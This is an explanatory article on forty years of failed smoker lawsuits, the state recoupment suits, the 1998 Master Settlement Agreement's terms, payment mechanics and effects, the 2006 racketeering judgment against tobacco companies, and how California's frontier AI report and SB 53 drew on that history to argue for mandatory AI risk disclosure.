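# Tobacco litigation and the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement as a precedent for AI governance

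## How lawsuits against tobacco companies failed for forty years and then succeeded

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers in the United States settled with 46 states over the cost of treating sick smokers. Under this Master Settlement Agreement (MSA), the companies promised the states about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on how they market cigarettes. Individual smokers had been suing the same companies since 1954, and for forty years none collected any damages.

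Lawyers and policy writers now cite this history to argue that lawsuits can govern AI companies where legislatures have not acted. They also argue that AI companies hide what they know about the harm their products do, as tobacco companies did.

### The first suits

Smokers sue cigarette makers under tort law, which allows people injured by civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud to seek damages. Claims over harmful products usually fall under product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective designs or missing warnings. Some forms of product liability, known as strict liability, don't require the injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

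Ira Charles Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, filed the first such suit against R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis in March 1954. Hundreds of smokers and their families followed. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) cites estimates of 275 to 813 suits over the next forty years and finds no plaintiff who prevailed.

The early plaintiffs mostly alleged that the companies had negligently failed to warn them, or had broken a merchant's implied promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. Because negligence covers only harm that a maker could have foreseen, plaintiffs had to prove both that cigarettes caused the cancer and that the industry should have warned of it. This required experts in pathology, oncology, epidemiology and advertising.

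The companies set out to make suing them as expensive as possible. Lung cancer was already killing more than 25,000 Americans a year in the mid-1950s, so a single payout could have drawn thousands more claims. In a 1977 memorandum, industry leaders told their lawyers to "refuse to settle any case for any amount". Spending far more to defend a suit than it was worth made sense because each plaintiff's defeat discouraged the next lawyer from filing.

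The companies used discovery to wear plaintiffs down. In this stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. The companies' lawyers questioned plaintiffs' neighbours, former spouses and childhood friends. One woman dropped her suits after days of questions about her infertility and her adopted son's suicide. The companies refused to answer simple questions about themselves and persuaded judges to issue protective orders that barred plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they did obtain. Most of those lawyers worked alone, and each had to start from nothing. By R.J. Reynolds's own count, plaintiffs brought 127 cases between 1954 and June 1980, and eight went to trial.

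### Cipollone v. Liggett

At trial the companies relied heavily on assumption of risk, the defence that an injured person knew the danger and accepted it. This was hard to reconcile with their insistence that nobody had proved smoking causes cancer, but it appealed to jurors who thought smokers were responsible for their own choices. From the 1980s the companies also argued preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, sometimes including state-law damages claims. Congress had required a warning on cigarette packs from January 1966 and strengthened the wording in a second statute in 1969. The companies argued that these laws barred state courts from deciding that they should have warned smokers more clearly.

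Rose Cipollone faced both defences. She had smoked one to two packs a day since 1942. She and her husband Antonio sued Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard in federal court in New Jersey in August 1983, and she died of lung cancer the next year. In 1986 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that federal law protected the companies from claims about their advertising and warnings after 1965. The remaining claims went to a trial that lasted four months.

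Darnell and Nadler record in *Important Rulings Emanating from the Cipollone Tobacco Trial* that the jury returned its verdict on 13 June 1988. Jurors rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy. They found that Liggett had failed to warn of the hazards before 1966, but they awarded Rose Cipollone's estate nothing because they believed she had known the danger and was 80% responsible. They awarded her husband $400,000 for breach of express warranty, which means breaking an explicit promise about the goods. Liggett had run magazine advertisements in 1952 that urged readers to "play safe" and smoke its Chesterfield brand.

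The award was overturned on appeal. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, Judge Becker (1990) held that the trial court should have let Liggett try to prove that Cipollone never believed the advertisements. He also ordered a new trial on the failure-to-warn claim. The jury had counted her smoking after 1965 against her, but the preemption ruling stopped it from considering the companies' conduct in those years, and Becker thought this imbalance unacceptable.

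The Supreme Court considered only preemption and ruled on 24 June 1992. Justice Stevens (1992), in *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims*, read the 1965 statute as no bar to damages claims. The 1969 statute was broader. It forbids any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in cigarette advertising or promotion, so Stevens examined the legal duty behind each claim. Federal law displaced the claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more warnings and that the companies' advertising had cancelled out the printed warnings, because both rested on such a requirement. But a fraud claim rests on the general duty not to deceive, and a warranty claim rests on a promise the company chose to make. Both survived, as did conspiracy claims and claims about the companies' testing and research. Only three other justices joined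 this part of the opinion. Justice Blackmun and two colleagues would have let every claim proceed.

In November 1992 the family dropped the case, despite having a favourable ruling from the Supreme Court and a retrial scheduled. Their law firm had spent more than $500,000 out of pocket, on top of its lawyers' time, and had decided to stop. In another New Jersey case, *Haines v. Liggett*, the plaintiff's firm asked to withdraw after its costs passed $5 million.

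### Class actions

The next plaintiffs' lawyers had money. In March 1994 about sixty leading firms, many of them veterans of the asbestos suits of the 1980s, put in $100,000 each to bring *Castano v. American Tobacco*. This class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone with the same claim, covered some 90 million people. Whistleblowers had begun to release internal company documents the year before. The firms alleged that the companies had hidden what they knew about nicotine and adjusted its level to keep smokers hooked. They sued over addiction rather than cancer, so they did not have to prove what had caused any particular person's disease.

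A federal judge in Louisiana allowed the class action, but in 1996 the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision because state laws differed too much for one case to resolve everyone's claims.

Individual smokers began to win around this time. In 1996, a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a former air-traffic controller who had lost half a lung to cancer. In *Engle*, a class action limited to Florida, the jury awarded $144.8 billion in punitive damages. The state's supreme court threw out the award in 2006 but let class members sue individually using findings from the first trial, including that smoking causes certain diseases and that the companies had concealed its effects. By July 2019, these suits had produced 102 verdicts for plaintiffs, 102 for the companies and 54 mistrials. Engstrom and Rabin describe suits by smokers as still risky, expensive and slow. Pressure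 from a different plaintiff brought the industry to negotiate.

### A plaintiff that had never smoked

On 23 May 1994 Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, filed the first recoupment suit against the industry. In such a suit, a state seeks to recover what it has spent treating people whom a product made ill. *State Recoupment Actions*, which Moore wrote in 1996 with his private co-counsel, Charles Mikhail, explains their reasoning. Both men were advocates in a case that was still under way, so the article is better evidence of their theory than of the merits of the companies' answers to it.

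Moore based his theory on Mississippi's legal duty to pay for the care of people too poor to pay for themselves. He put the yearly bill for tobacco-related illness at about $100 million. The companies had caused that expense and kept the profits, so in Moore's view the state had been paying their debt. He sought restitution and an order against marketing to children. He also alleged a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or safety that a state can sue to end. Governments had used nuisance law before to recover the cost of cleaning up pollution, and Moore applied the same reasoning to hospital bills.

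The assumption-of-risk defense did not apply when the state was the plaintiff. Smokers had chosen to smoke, at least at first, but Mississippi was suing over medical costs it had no choice about paying.

The method of proof also changed. A smoker who sued had to prove what had caused their own illness. Moore's team proposed to compare the medical costs of smokers and non-smokers in a national sample, estimate the share of spending due to smoking, adjust it for the state's smoking habits, and apply it to actual spending by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for the poor. Federal researchers had already made a similar national estimate, attributing $21.9 billion of the $308.7 billion in medical spending in 1987, or 7.1%, to smoking. Medicaid had paid about $2.2 billion of the $21.9 billion. No patient had to testify in a recoupment suit, so the companies had nobody to question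 the way they had questioned Rose Cipollone, who sat through four days of questions, including some about whether she bit her fingernails.

Private law firms carried the cost, working for Mississippi and later other states under contingency-fee contracts that paid them only if they won. Moore planned to ask the court to set their fee on top of the state's recovery. He also avoided juries by filing in chancery court, where a judge decides both the law and the facts. The reference publisher EBSCO links that choice to juries' record in earlier tobacco cases.

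### How the companies answered

The companies objected to the lack of a jury and disputed Moore's right to sue at all. Mississippi's governor, Kirk Fordice, sided with them, arguing that a suit over Medicaid money needed his approval. The political scientist Martha Derthick notes that many attorneys general have broad discretion to act independently of the rest of their state's government, and that 43 states elect them. The chancery judge sustained Moore's claims on 21 February 1995 and refused to send the case to a jury court. In March 1997 the state's supreme court rejected petitions from the companies and from Fordice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi High Court Allows Suit Against Tobacco Firms*. A West Virginia court, however, held that its state's attorney general could not bring such equitable claims. Florida and Massachusetts gave their lawyers a stronger legal basis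 through statutes on the recovery of health care costs, according to *Tobacco* (Hering 2018), a chapter in the attorneys general's own handbook.

The companies also tried to bring individual smokers back into the case by asking for the medical records and testimony of Medicaid patients, to check each diagnosis and learn why each person had smoked. Moore and Mikhail replied that this would turn one suit into thousands, and that the companies could have their own experts challenge the statistics.

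The companies' most notorious argument was that if smoking kills people early, it spares the state the cost of their old age, and a court should subtract that saving, along with cigarette taxes, from whatever the state had spent. Moore and Mikhail called the argument ghoulish. They replied that a wrongdoer gets no credit for benefits its victim receives from other sources, and that smokers, not the companies, had paid the taxes. If a state claims the net harm that tobacco does to its budget, early deaths arguably belong in the calculation. But Mississippi claimed only repayment of particular bills, and savings elsewhere do not matter to that claim. Moore asked the court to exclude evidence of the savings, and the case settled before a trial could test the argument.

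Moore had insisted that Mississippi was suing in its own right, but not all legal scholars accepted that a state has a claim separate from its citizens' claims. Dagan and White's *Governments, Citizens, and Injurious Industries* describes both important benefits and grave dangers in letting governments claim reimbursement. It proposes basing these claims on subrogation, the rule that lets whoever pays an injured person's costs take over that person's claim. A state that took over smokers' claims this way would ordinarily face the same defenses the smokers did, including assumption of risk.

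The early rulings were dangerous for the companies even without a verdict. After judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss the suits in 1995, discovery began, and this time the plaintiffs had the money and staff to pursue it.

### The bargain that needed Congress

In March 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, became the first to settle. It agreed to pay five states $5 million plus continuing payments from its profits, and to stop advertising aimed at children. Fridy notes that no tobacco company had previously reported paying to settle a smoking suit. By the summer of 1997 forty states had sued, and the industry's legal fees exceeded $600 million a year.

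In June 1997 the states and the major companies announced a "global settlement". The companies would pay about $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation of nicotine by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and commit to targets for reducing underage smoking. In return they would get protection from lawsuits:

- The state suits would end, and nobody could bring a class action.
- Individual smokers could still sue, but not for punitive damages over past conduct.
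- The companies' total liability on future individual claims could not exceed $5 billion in any year.

The deal went to Congress as proposed legislation because the attorneys general could give up only their own states' claims. They could not limit the rights of smokers who were not part of their suits or give a federal agency new authority.

Congress changed the terms. Senator John McCain of Arizona carried a bill that kept nearly all the public health measures, raised the payments to $516 billion and, by Hering's account, removed the immunity from suits. The companies had offered to pay and accept regulation in exchange for that immunity. Without it, they would have paid more and still faced future lawsuits, so they had little reason to support the bill, which failed in 1998.

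### Four states settle alone

The companies had already begun to settle with the states whose trials were closest. Mississippi settled first, less than a week before its trial. The Clarion-Ledger, a Mississippi newspaper, dates the settlement to 3 July 1997 and puts it at $3.366 billion. *Mike Moore*, a profile by the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, gives a later figure of $4.1 billion. Florida and Texas settled next. Minnesota settled for $6.5 billion in May 1998, during closing arguments. Engstrom and Rabin put the total for the four states at about $40 billion, payable over 25 years.

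None of the four settlements needed Congress to act, because each ended only that state's own suit. The other 46 states settled together in the same way that November. The recoupment theory that led the industry to settle had survived motions to dismiss, but no state had taken it through a full trial to a verdict.

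## What the Master Settlement Agreement required and what it achieved

The states and the four companies settled on 23 November 1998. The states gave up their claims over the companies' past conduct and any future claims for the cost of treating smokers. The companies admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement omitted the limits on smokers' own lawsuits that the companies had sought in the failed 1997 deal, as well as that deal's provision for federal regulation of nicotine.

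### The terms

R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), the company's online copy of the text, sets out several types of payment by the tobacco companies. Start-up payments until 2003 totalled about $12.7 billion, including a first instalment of $2.4 billion. Annual payments began at $4.5 billion in 2000, rose to $9 billion in 2018 and continue indefinitely. The companies also paid $861 million a year between 2008 and 2017 to reward the states that had contributed most to the litigation. All these figures are base amounts, which a formula adjusts.

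The states divide the annual payments by fixed percentages, which according to Hering roughly match each state's number of Medicaid recipients. They can spend the money on anything, but the companies promised not to support spending it on programmes unrelated to tobacco or health.

The agreement bans marketing that targets anyone under 18. It also bans the use of cartoons, including R.J. Reynolds's Joe Camel, except for drawings already on cigarette packs in July 1998. The companies had 150 days to take down their billboards and public transport advertisements, and states could use the remaining leases for anti-smoking posters at the companies' expense. From July 1999 the companies could no longer sell or give away clothing and other merchandise with cigarette brand names. Each company may sponsor one event or series a year under a brand name, but not concerts or the main team sports. A whole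 season of NASCAR motor racing counts as one sponsorship. Companies may not pay to have cigarettes appear in films, or hand out free samples where minors are present.

Much marketing remained legal. Shops can still display cigarette advertisements of up to 14 square feet outside, and the companies can offer discounts. The companies promised not to oppose certain state bills on youth smoking, such as limits on vending machines, but they remain free to oppose tobacco taxes.

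The agreement also required the companies to dissolve the Tobacco Institute, which spoke for them in public, and two bodies that funded research, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The companies may form new trade associations, but these must keep minutes of their board meetings for at least five years and cannot share lawyers with member companies. The companies had to put documents from the lawsuits online. They also paid $250 million over ten years for an anti-smoking foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, and $1.45 billion for its public education campaign. The foundation may not lobby, and it may not use the education money for a "personal attack" on any person or company.

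In each state, a judge entered the main marketing limits as a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order. A company that violates the judgment can face fines, contempt proceedings or criminal sanctions, but its executives cannot. Changing the judgment's marketing limits requires the agreement of the state and every affected company.

### How the payments work

Each annual payment starts from that year's base amount. An inflation adjustment raises it by 3% or the rise in consumer prices, whichever is greater, and these increases compound. In an example on the California Attorney General's *Tobacco Manufacturers* page, three years of adjustments turn a base of $6.5 billion into $7.14 billion.

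The volume adjustment then compares the number of cigarettes the four companies shipped in the previous year with a fixed base of about 476 billion. If shipments are lower, the payment falls by 98% of the percentage decline. A further deduction of about 12% (11% since 2018) accounts for the four states that had settled separately. The companies then divide the bill according to their shares of the previous year's shipments.

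Suppose the base amount is $8 billion and accumulated inflation has raised it by 25%, to $10 billion. The table shows what the companies would owe at three levels of sales, using the 12.45% deduction that applied until 2007.

| Shipments compared with the base | After volume adjustment | After deduction for the four states | Bill for a company with half the shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10.00 billion | $8.76 billion | $4.38 billion |
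| 20% lower | $8.04 billion | $7.04 billion | $3.52 billion |
| 40% lower | $6.08 billion | $5.32 billion | $2.66 billion |

The total falls with sales, but the charge per pack stays at about 37 cents in every row. A company therefore owes money for each pack it sells now, regardless of what it sold or concealed in the past. Under one clause, however, the states also recover a quarter of any cigarette profits above the companies' inflation-adjusted 1996 level, up to the amount the volume adjustment removed.

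Both sides expected sales to fall. Heidi Heitkamp, who helped negotiate for North Dakota, told a 1999 hearing of the state's legislature that Philip Morris's controller had forecast a 30% decline over ten years. Falling sales have since reduced the payments substantially. Inflation adjustments since 2000 would by now have more than doubled the $9 billion base, but in *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimates that states will receive only about $7 billion in settlement money in fiscal year 2026.

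### Protection from cheaper rivals

A cigarette maker that signs the MSA, at the start or later, is called a participating manufacturer. The four original signatories feared that companies outside the agreement would undercut them, since outsiders owed no payments and could advertise as they liked. Two connected provisions addressed this concern.

The first, the non-participating manufacturer adjustment, cuts the payments to the states if the signatories lose market share. Up to a threshold, the payments fall by 3% for each percentage point lost since 1997 beyond the first two. If the signatories' share fell from 97% to 90%, for example, five points would count and the payments would fall by 15%. The cut applies only if a firm of economists decides that the settlement was a significant cause of the loss.

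A state can avoid the cut by passing and diligently enforcing an escrow law, which is the second provision. Its share of the cut then falls on the states without such a law, so a lone holdout could lose its whole payment for the year. All 46 states had passed the law by October 2000.

Under a state's escrow law, every cigarette maker outside the MSA must either join it or pay into an escrow account for each cigarette it sells in the state. Since 2007 the deposit has been 1.88 cents a cigarette before adjustment for inflation, or about 38 cents a pack, which is nearly what the signatories pay. The money is held to pay any future judgment or settlement over the state's health costs. The company receives the interest, and after 25 years it gets back whatever such claims have not used.

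The early escrow laws worked badly. Hering reports that a company could sell cigarettes for up to 16 months before a state could sue it for not paying, and many companies were abroad and hard to reach. A loophole also let companies recover deposits that exceeded the state's share of what they would have paid nationally under the MSA. Because Missouri's share is about 2%, a company that sold nearly all its cigarettes there could get back almost 98% of its deposits. All but one of the states have since closed the loophole. States also began publishing lists of approved brands and banning the sale of any others. More than 40 smaller manufacturers eventually joined the MSA.

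### Effects on prices and smoking

Immediately after the settlement, the four companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, or about 20%. Cutler, Gruber and colleagues projected the effect on smoking in *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (2002). Massachusetts had employed them as experts on its Medicaid costs. Earlier research suggested that demand falls by about 4% when the price rises by 10%, so they expected the increase to cut sales by about 8%. Sales fell by about 6.5% in 1999. They projected that the settlement would eventually reduce smoking by 11% to 13%, with nine-tenths of the reduction coming from the price rise and the rest from anti-smoking advertising.

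They assumed that the marketing limits would have no effect on smoking, partly because outdoor and transit advertising made up only 6.3% of the industry's advertising spending in 1996, and sponsorship of public events 3.4%. Even if total advertising had fallen by 10%, the most favourable research they cited implied only a 0.6% fall in smoking, and the companies could move the money elsewhere. The companies seem to have done so. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, report that the companies' marketing spending increased after the settlement and that most of the increase went on price discounts. Discounts would have offset some of the price rise, which was responsible for most of the reduction in smoking.

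*Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* tests the effect on prices and taxes more directly. It compares state cigarette taxes before and after the settlement, using beer taxes to control for general changes in how states tax such products. Cigarette taxes were about 10 cents higher after the settlement than they would otherwise have been. The study attributes the higher cigarette prices to how the settlement structured the payments and to the small number of companies in the market.

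Smoking among teenagers has fallen much further than any of these estimates. Hering reports that the share of American pupils who had smoked in the previous month peaked in 1996–97 and by 2018 had fallen 91% among 13- and 14-year-olds and 74% among those in their last year of school. Adult smoking fell from 23.3% in 2000 to 10.8% in 2023, according to the American Lung Association (2026). These declines can't all be attributed to the settlement, because states raised taxes and restricted smoking in public places over the same period, and Congress later acted too.

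Other research suggests that price influences young smokers most. Gruber (2000), in *Youth Smoking in the U.S.*, found little consistent evidence that other policies reduced youth smoking, although restrictions on sales to minors may have reduced how much young smokers smoked. Huang and Chaloupka, in *The Impact of the 2009 Federal Tobacco Excise Tax Increase*, used a national survey of pupils and found that the share who had smoked in the past month fell by between 9.7% and 13.3% immediately after the large tax increase.

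Cutler and colleagues valued the longer lives that Massachusetts residents would gain by 2025 at about $65 billion. Over the same period, the state's settlement payments were worth about $4 billion, and it would save only $0.1 billion on Medicaid. Smokers enjoy smoking, so some economists would subtract the lost pleasure from the $65 billion. If people choose to smoke with full knowledge of the consequences and no regrets, that subtraction would remove most of the gain. Cutler and colleagues did not say how much to subtract, but they thought that even a small share of the health benefits would outweigh every other effect on economic welfare.

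### How the states spent the money

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends that the states together spend $3.3 billion a year on preventing tobacco use and helping smokers quit. In fiscal year 2026 they will spend $728.6 million, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. This is 3.4% of the $21.7 billion they will collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and about a tenth of the settlement money alone. Only Maine spends what the CDC recommends. The campaign lobbies for this spending, but the gap is too large to be explained by how it counts. Even without adjusting for inflation, states spent slightly more in 2002, $749.7 million, according to the campaign's *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*.

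Kentucky, a tobacco-growing state, puts half its settlement money toward helping farms diversify, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*. The state divides the rest between early childhood programmes and health care, and sets nothing aside for tobacco prevention.

Some states sold part of their future payments for cash through securitisation, in which a public body issues bonds and repays investors from the settlement money as it arrives. Washington State's Tobacco Settlement Authority sold such bonds in 2018, backed by part of the state's settlement revenue. Bondholders lose money if people give up smoking faster than expected. States that kept their payments carry that risk themselves, which gives them a financial interest in the cigarette sales that their health departments are trying to reduce.

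### The cartel critique

Free-market critics describe the MSA as a price-fixing cartel that the states enforce. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) gives the most careful account of the economics behind this charge.

Viscusi and Hersch start from the fact that the settlement payments depend on current sales. A company that pays ordinary damages, which are a fixed sum for past harm, cannot easily recover the money by raising prices, because its rivals would undercut it. A charge on every pack raises all the signatories' costs, so they can all raise prices together. Viscusi and Hersch calculate the charge at 33 cents a pack for 2004 to 2007, or 40 cents with the four separate state settlements included. The companies' 45-cent price rise was enough to cover it, so most of the settlement's cost fell on smokers, the people the companies had allegedly wronged.

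New competitors would normally limit such a price rise. The escrow laws prevent this by requiring newcomers to pay about the same amount per pack, even though a company founded after 1998 had no part in the industry's deception in the 1950s. Even a company that invented a completely safe cigarette would have to pay. Viscusi and Hersch call the result a "competitive shield" and point out that neither smokers nor potential new companies were represented in the negotiations. The libertarian Cato Institute called the agreement "a collusive tobacco settlement that is bilking millions of smokers".

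Viscusi also put figures on the argument that smokers' early deaths save money, which Mississippi's lawyers called ghoulish. He estimated that a pack of cigarettes in 1995 added 58 cents to the nation's medical costs but produced a net saving of 32 cents, mostly through lower pension costs. Viscusi and Hersch say the industry had never made this argument and that Mississippi was attacking Viscusi's own working paper.

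Describing the payments as a tax seems accurate, and Cutler and colleagues, who favour the settlement's results, also treat them as one. The evidence on competition is less clear. Viscusi and Hersch found no evident change in industry concentration, which could mean that the escrow laws did little harm or that they succeeded in preserving the big companies' position.

The courts rejected the antitrust challenges without settling the economic question. In *A.D. Bedell v. Philip Morris* (2001), a cigarette wholesaler sued the companies under federal antitrust law. The Third Circuit agreed that the complaint described a restraint of trade, and it denied the companies the immunity for state-run programmes because the states did not supervise cigarette prices. But it dismissed the case under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which exempts petitioning the government from antitrust liability. The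 court held that negotiating a settlement with state governments counts as petitioning. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Hering reports that every other challenge to the MSA and the escrow laws decided by 2018 had also failed.

Public health advocates answer that the country needed higher prices. Antitrust law treats higher prices and lower output as harms, but with cigarettes lower output means fewer deaths. This is a strong reply to the complaint about prices, but a weaker justification for the escrow laws' treatment of newcomers or for letting state governments keep the money without a legislature having voted for the charge. Poorer people also bear most of the burden because they smoke more. Cutler and colleagues reply that smokers also receive most of the health benefits, though they concede that the poorest smokers may be the least likely to quit.

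### Regulation through litigation

The MSA is the best-known American case of regulation through litigation, in which lawsuits and settlements impose industry-wide rules that a legislature has not passed. Congress had just failed to pass a tobacco bill when the settlement was reached, and the MSA required tobacco companies to remove their billboards within five months. In *A Complex Achievement*, the tobacco-control lawyers Lester and Cork regard the MSA as proof that litigation is "a formidable tool in public health policy".

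A settlement can also impose restrictions that a state could not impose by law. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules that banned outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds. It held that federal law overrode the rules on cigarettes and that the rules on cigars and smokeless tobacco violated the right to free speech. Cigarette billboards did not return after the ruling, because the companies had already agreed in the settlement to give up almost all outdoor advertising.

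Opponents object to how the rules were made. A federal agency needs authority from Congress to regulate an industry, and it has to publish its proposals and consider the public's comments. But a small group of attorneys general negotiated the MSA in secret, and, as Viscusi and Hersch note, no state legislature ratified it. William Pryor, then Alabama's deputy attorney general, advised his state not to sue, arguing that the legislature should decide whether to raise tobacco taxes. Alabama never sued, but it joined the settlement and took its share. Viscusi and Hersch add that settlements of this kind can raise taxes but not lower them.

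Each of the 46 legislatures did have to pass an escrow law, but they voted under the threat of losing settlement money, so they were not free to choose whether to have the charge at all. The Cato Institute's *Tobacco and the Rule of Law* urged Congress to annul the settlement and also to reject a bill that would regulate cigarettes through the normal legislative process. Critics who hold both views object to tobacco regulation itself as much as to the method.

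### What took legislation

The MSA governs how its signatories sell cigarettes. It has almost no provisions on what cigarettes contain, and it gives no agency the power to write new rules as products change.

In 1996, the FDA tried to claim authority over cigarettes by classifying nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never given the agency this authority. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, existing law would require it to ban them because they were so dangerous, but Congress had repeatedly passed tobacco laws that assumed they would stay on sale.

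Congress granted the authority in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The FDA can now set standards for the contents of cigarettes, inspect factories and review new products before they go on sale. It can require lower nicotine levels, but not zero. The Act also banned most flavoured cigarettes, though not menthol, and stopped companies from describing cigarettes as "light" or "mild" without the FDA's permission. It binds all manufacturers, including those that did not sign the MSA. Viscusi and Hersch trace the law to Congress's failed attempts to settle the state suits, so the litigation may have helped bring it about.

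E-cigarettes show why the FDA's authority over tobacco matters. The MSA defines tobacco products as cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, so its marketing limits do not apply to e-cigarettes, which appeared later. The FDA extended its own rules to them in 2016. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2.25 million young Americans now use tobacco products, and more than 1.6 million of them use e-cigarettes.

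A settlement with American states also could not restrain the companies abroad. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005, commits more than 180 parties to measures such as health warnings, smoke-free public places and broad advertising bans. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

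## What the tobacco companies concealed, and whether AI companies do the same

The MSA settled the states' claims without establishing what the tobacco companies had known. A federal judge decided that question in 2006, after a trial that drew on decades of internal documents. The record shows that the companies privately knew smoking was harmful, denied it in public, coordinated the denial with their competitors, and paid for research meant to keep the question open. A company that only keeps quiet about its product, or only gives money to a university, has done less than the tobacco companies did.

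### The tobacco record

By the early 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1952 Reader's Digest brought the findings to a mass audience. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares how tobacco and technology companies have funded academics, reports that the tobacco companies accepted the studies' conclusions internally. In December 1953 the companies' presidents met in New York to plan a response and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to run it.

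In January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement signed by their presidents, in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The presidents said they believed their products did not injure health, and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also announced a joint body, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent research.

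By 1986 the council said it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this work was sound, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. Some of the money funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The grants also helped in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

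Internal papers show that the companies' public denials contradicted what they knew. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A 1969 memo from the same company read "Doubt is our product" and described doubt as the best way to compete with the facts the public had heard. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

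### The racketeering judgment

The US Department of Justice sued the major cigarette companies and two of their trade bodies in September 1999. A judge soon dismissed its claims to recover federal health spending. The remaining claim was under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law against organised crime that also allows civil suits against groups that commit repeated fraud through a common enterprise.

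Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government on 17 August 2006 in a 1,683-page opinion. She found that the companies had coordinated their public relations, research and marketing in a scheme to defraud the public. She also found that they had suppressed and destroyed evidence, and had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they manipulated nicotine levels and that they marketed to young people. An appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

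The government had asked for $289 billion of the companies' past profits and received none of it. RICO allows a court in a civil case to "prevent and restrain" violations, and the appeals court held that this covers only future violations, so a court cannot use it to take back profits from past ones. For the same reason, Kessler decided that she could not make the companies pay the $14 billion the government wanted for programmes to help smokers quit.

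To change the companies' future behaviour, Judge Gladys Kessler banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar". She also ordered the companies to publish their litigation documents, give the government their marketing data, and issue corrective statements on five subjects, including addiction and second-hand smoke. The companies fought over the wording for years, and the statements did not go up in shops until July 2023. In 2024, 37% of American adults said they had seen them there.

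### How the evidence came out

The first large set of documents came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson. His job was to sort the company's papers for its legal defence, and from 1988 he secretly copied about 4,000 pages. The firm sued him in 1993 and won a court order against disclosure, so he risked jail for contempt when he gave the papers to a private lawyer representing Mississippi in 1994. An anonymous sender mailed a set to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Brown & Williamson sued to get them back, but the California courts let the university publish them.

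Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993. He had signed a confidentiality agreement and could lose his severance pay and his family's health insurance if he broke it. In November 1995 he testified for Mississippi anyway, despite a Kentucky court order. He said that a company lawyer had cut damaging material from the minutes of a scientific meeting and that the chief executive had often described the business as nicotine delivery. The company sued him and gave reporters a 500-page dossier attacking his character, but The Wall Street Journal found little support for many of its charges. CBS had delayed broadcasting its interview with him because it feared a lawsuit.

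Williams and Wigand gave the states reason to believe that more evidence existed, and discovery then produced it in bulk. The MSA and Kessler's order made the companies publish it. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), which describes an AI tool for searching the UCSF archive, puts the archive at some 150 million pages. It now also covers other industries, such as drugs and fossil fuels. Akselrad and Proctor warn that companies wrote some of these documents with future lawsuits in mind. This matters for any comparison with AI companies, whose staff have grown up knowing that a court may one day read their messages.

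### The lesson California drew

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. He then asked three academic and policy leaders how the state should regulate such models. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), uses tobacco as an example of what happens when only the companies have the evidence about their products. It concludes that governments should require AI developers to disclose what they know about risks, and that outsiders should check those disclosures.

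The report does not accuse AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies. It says expressly that it is not suggesting their motives match, and it notes that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety plans. It bases its case on the imbalance of information, which exists whatever the motive. On a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing how they reduce them and 15% for disclosing how people use their models and with what effects.

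Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented it as following the report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that the bill's transparency reports are meant to prevent the kind of obfuscation that the tobacco companies practised.

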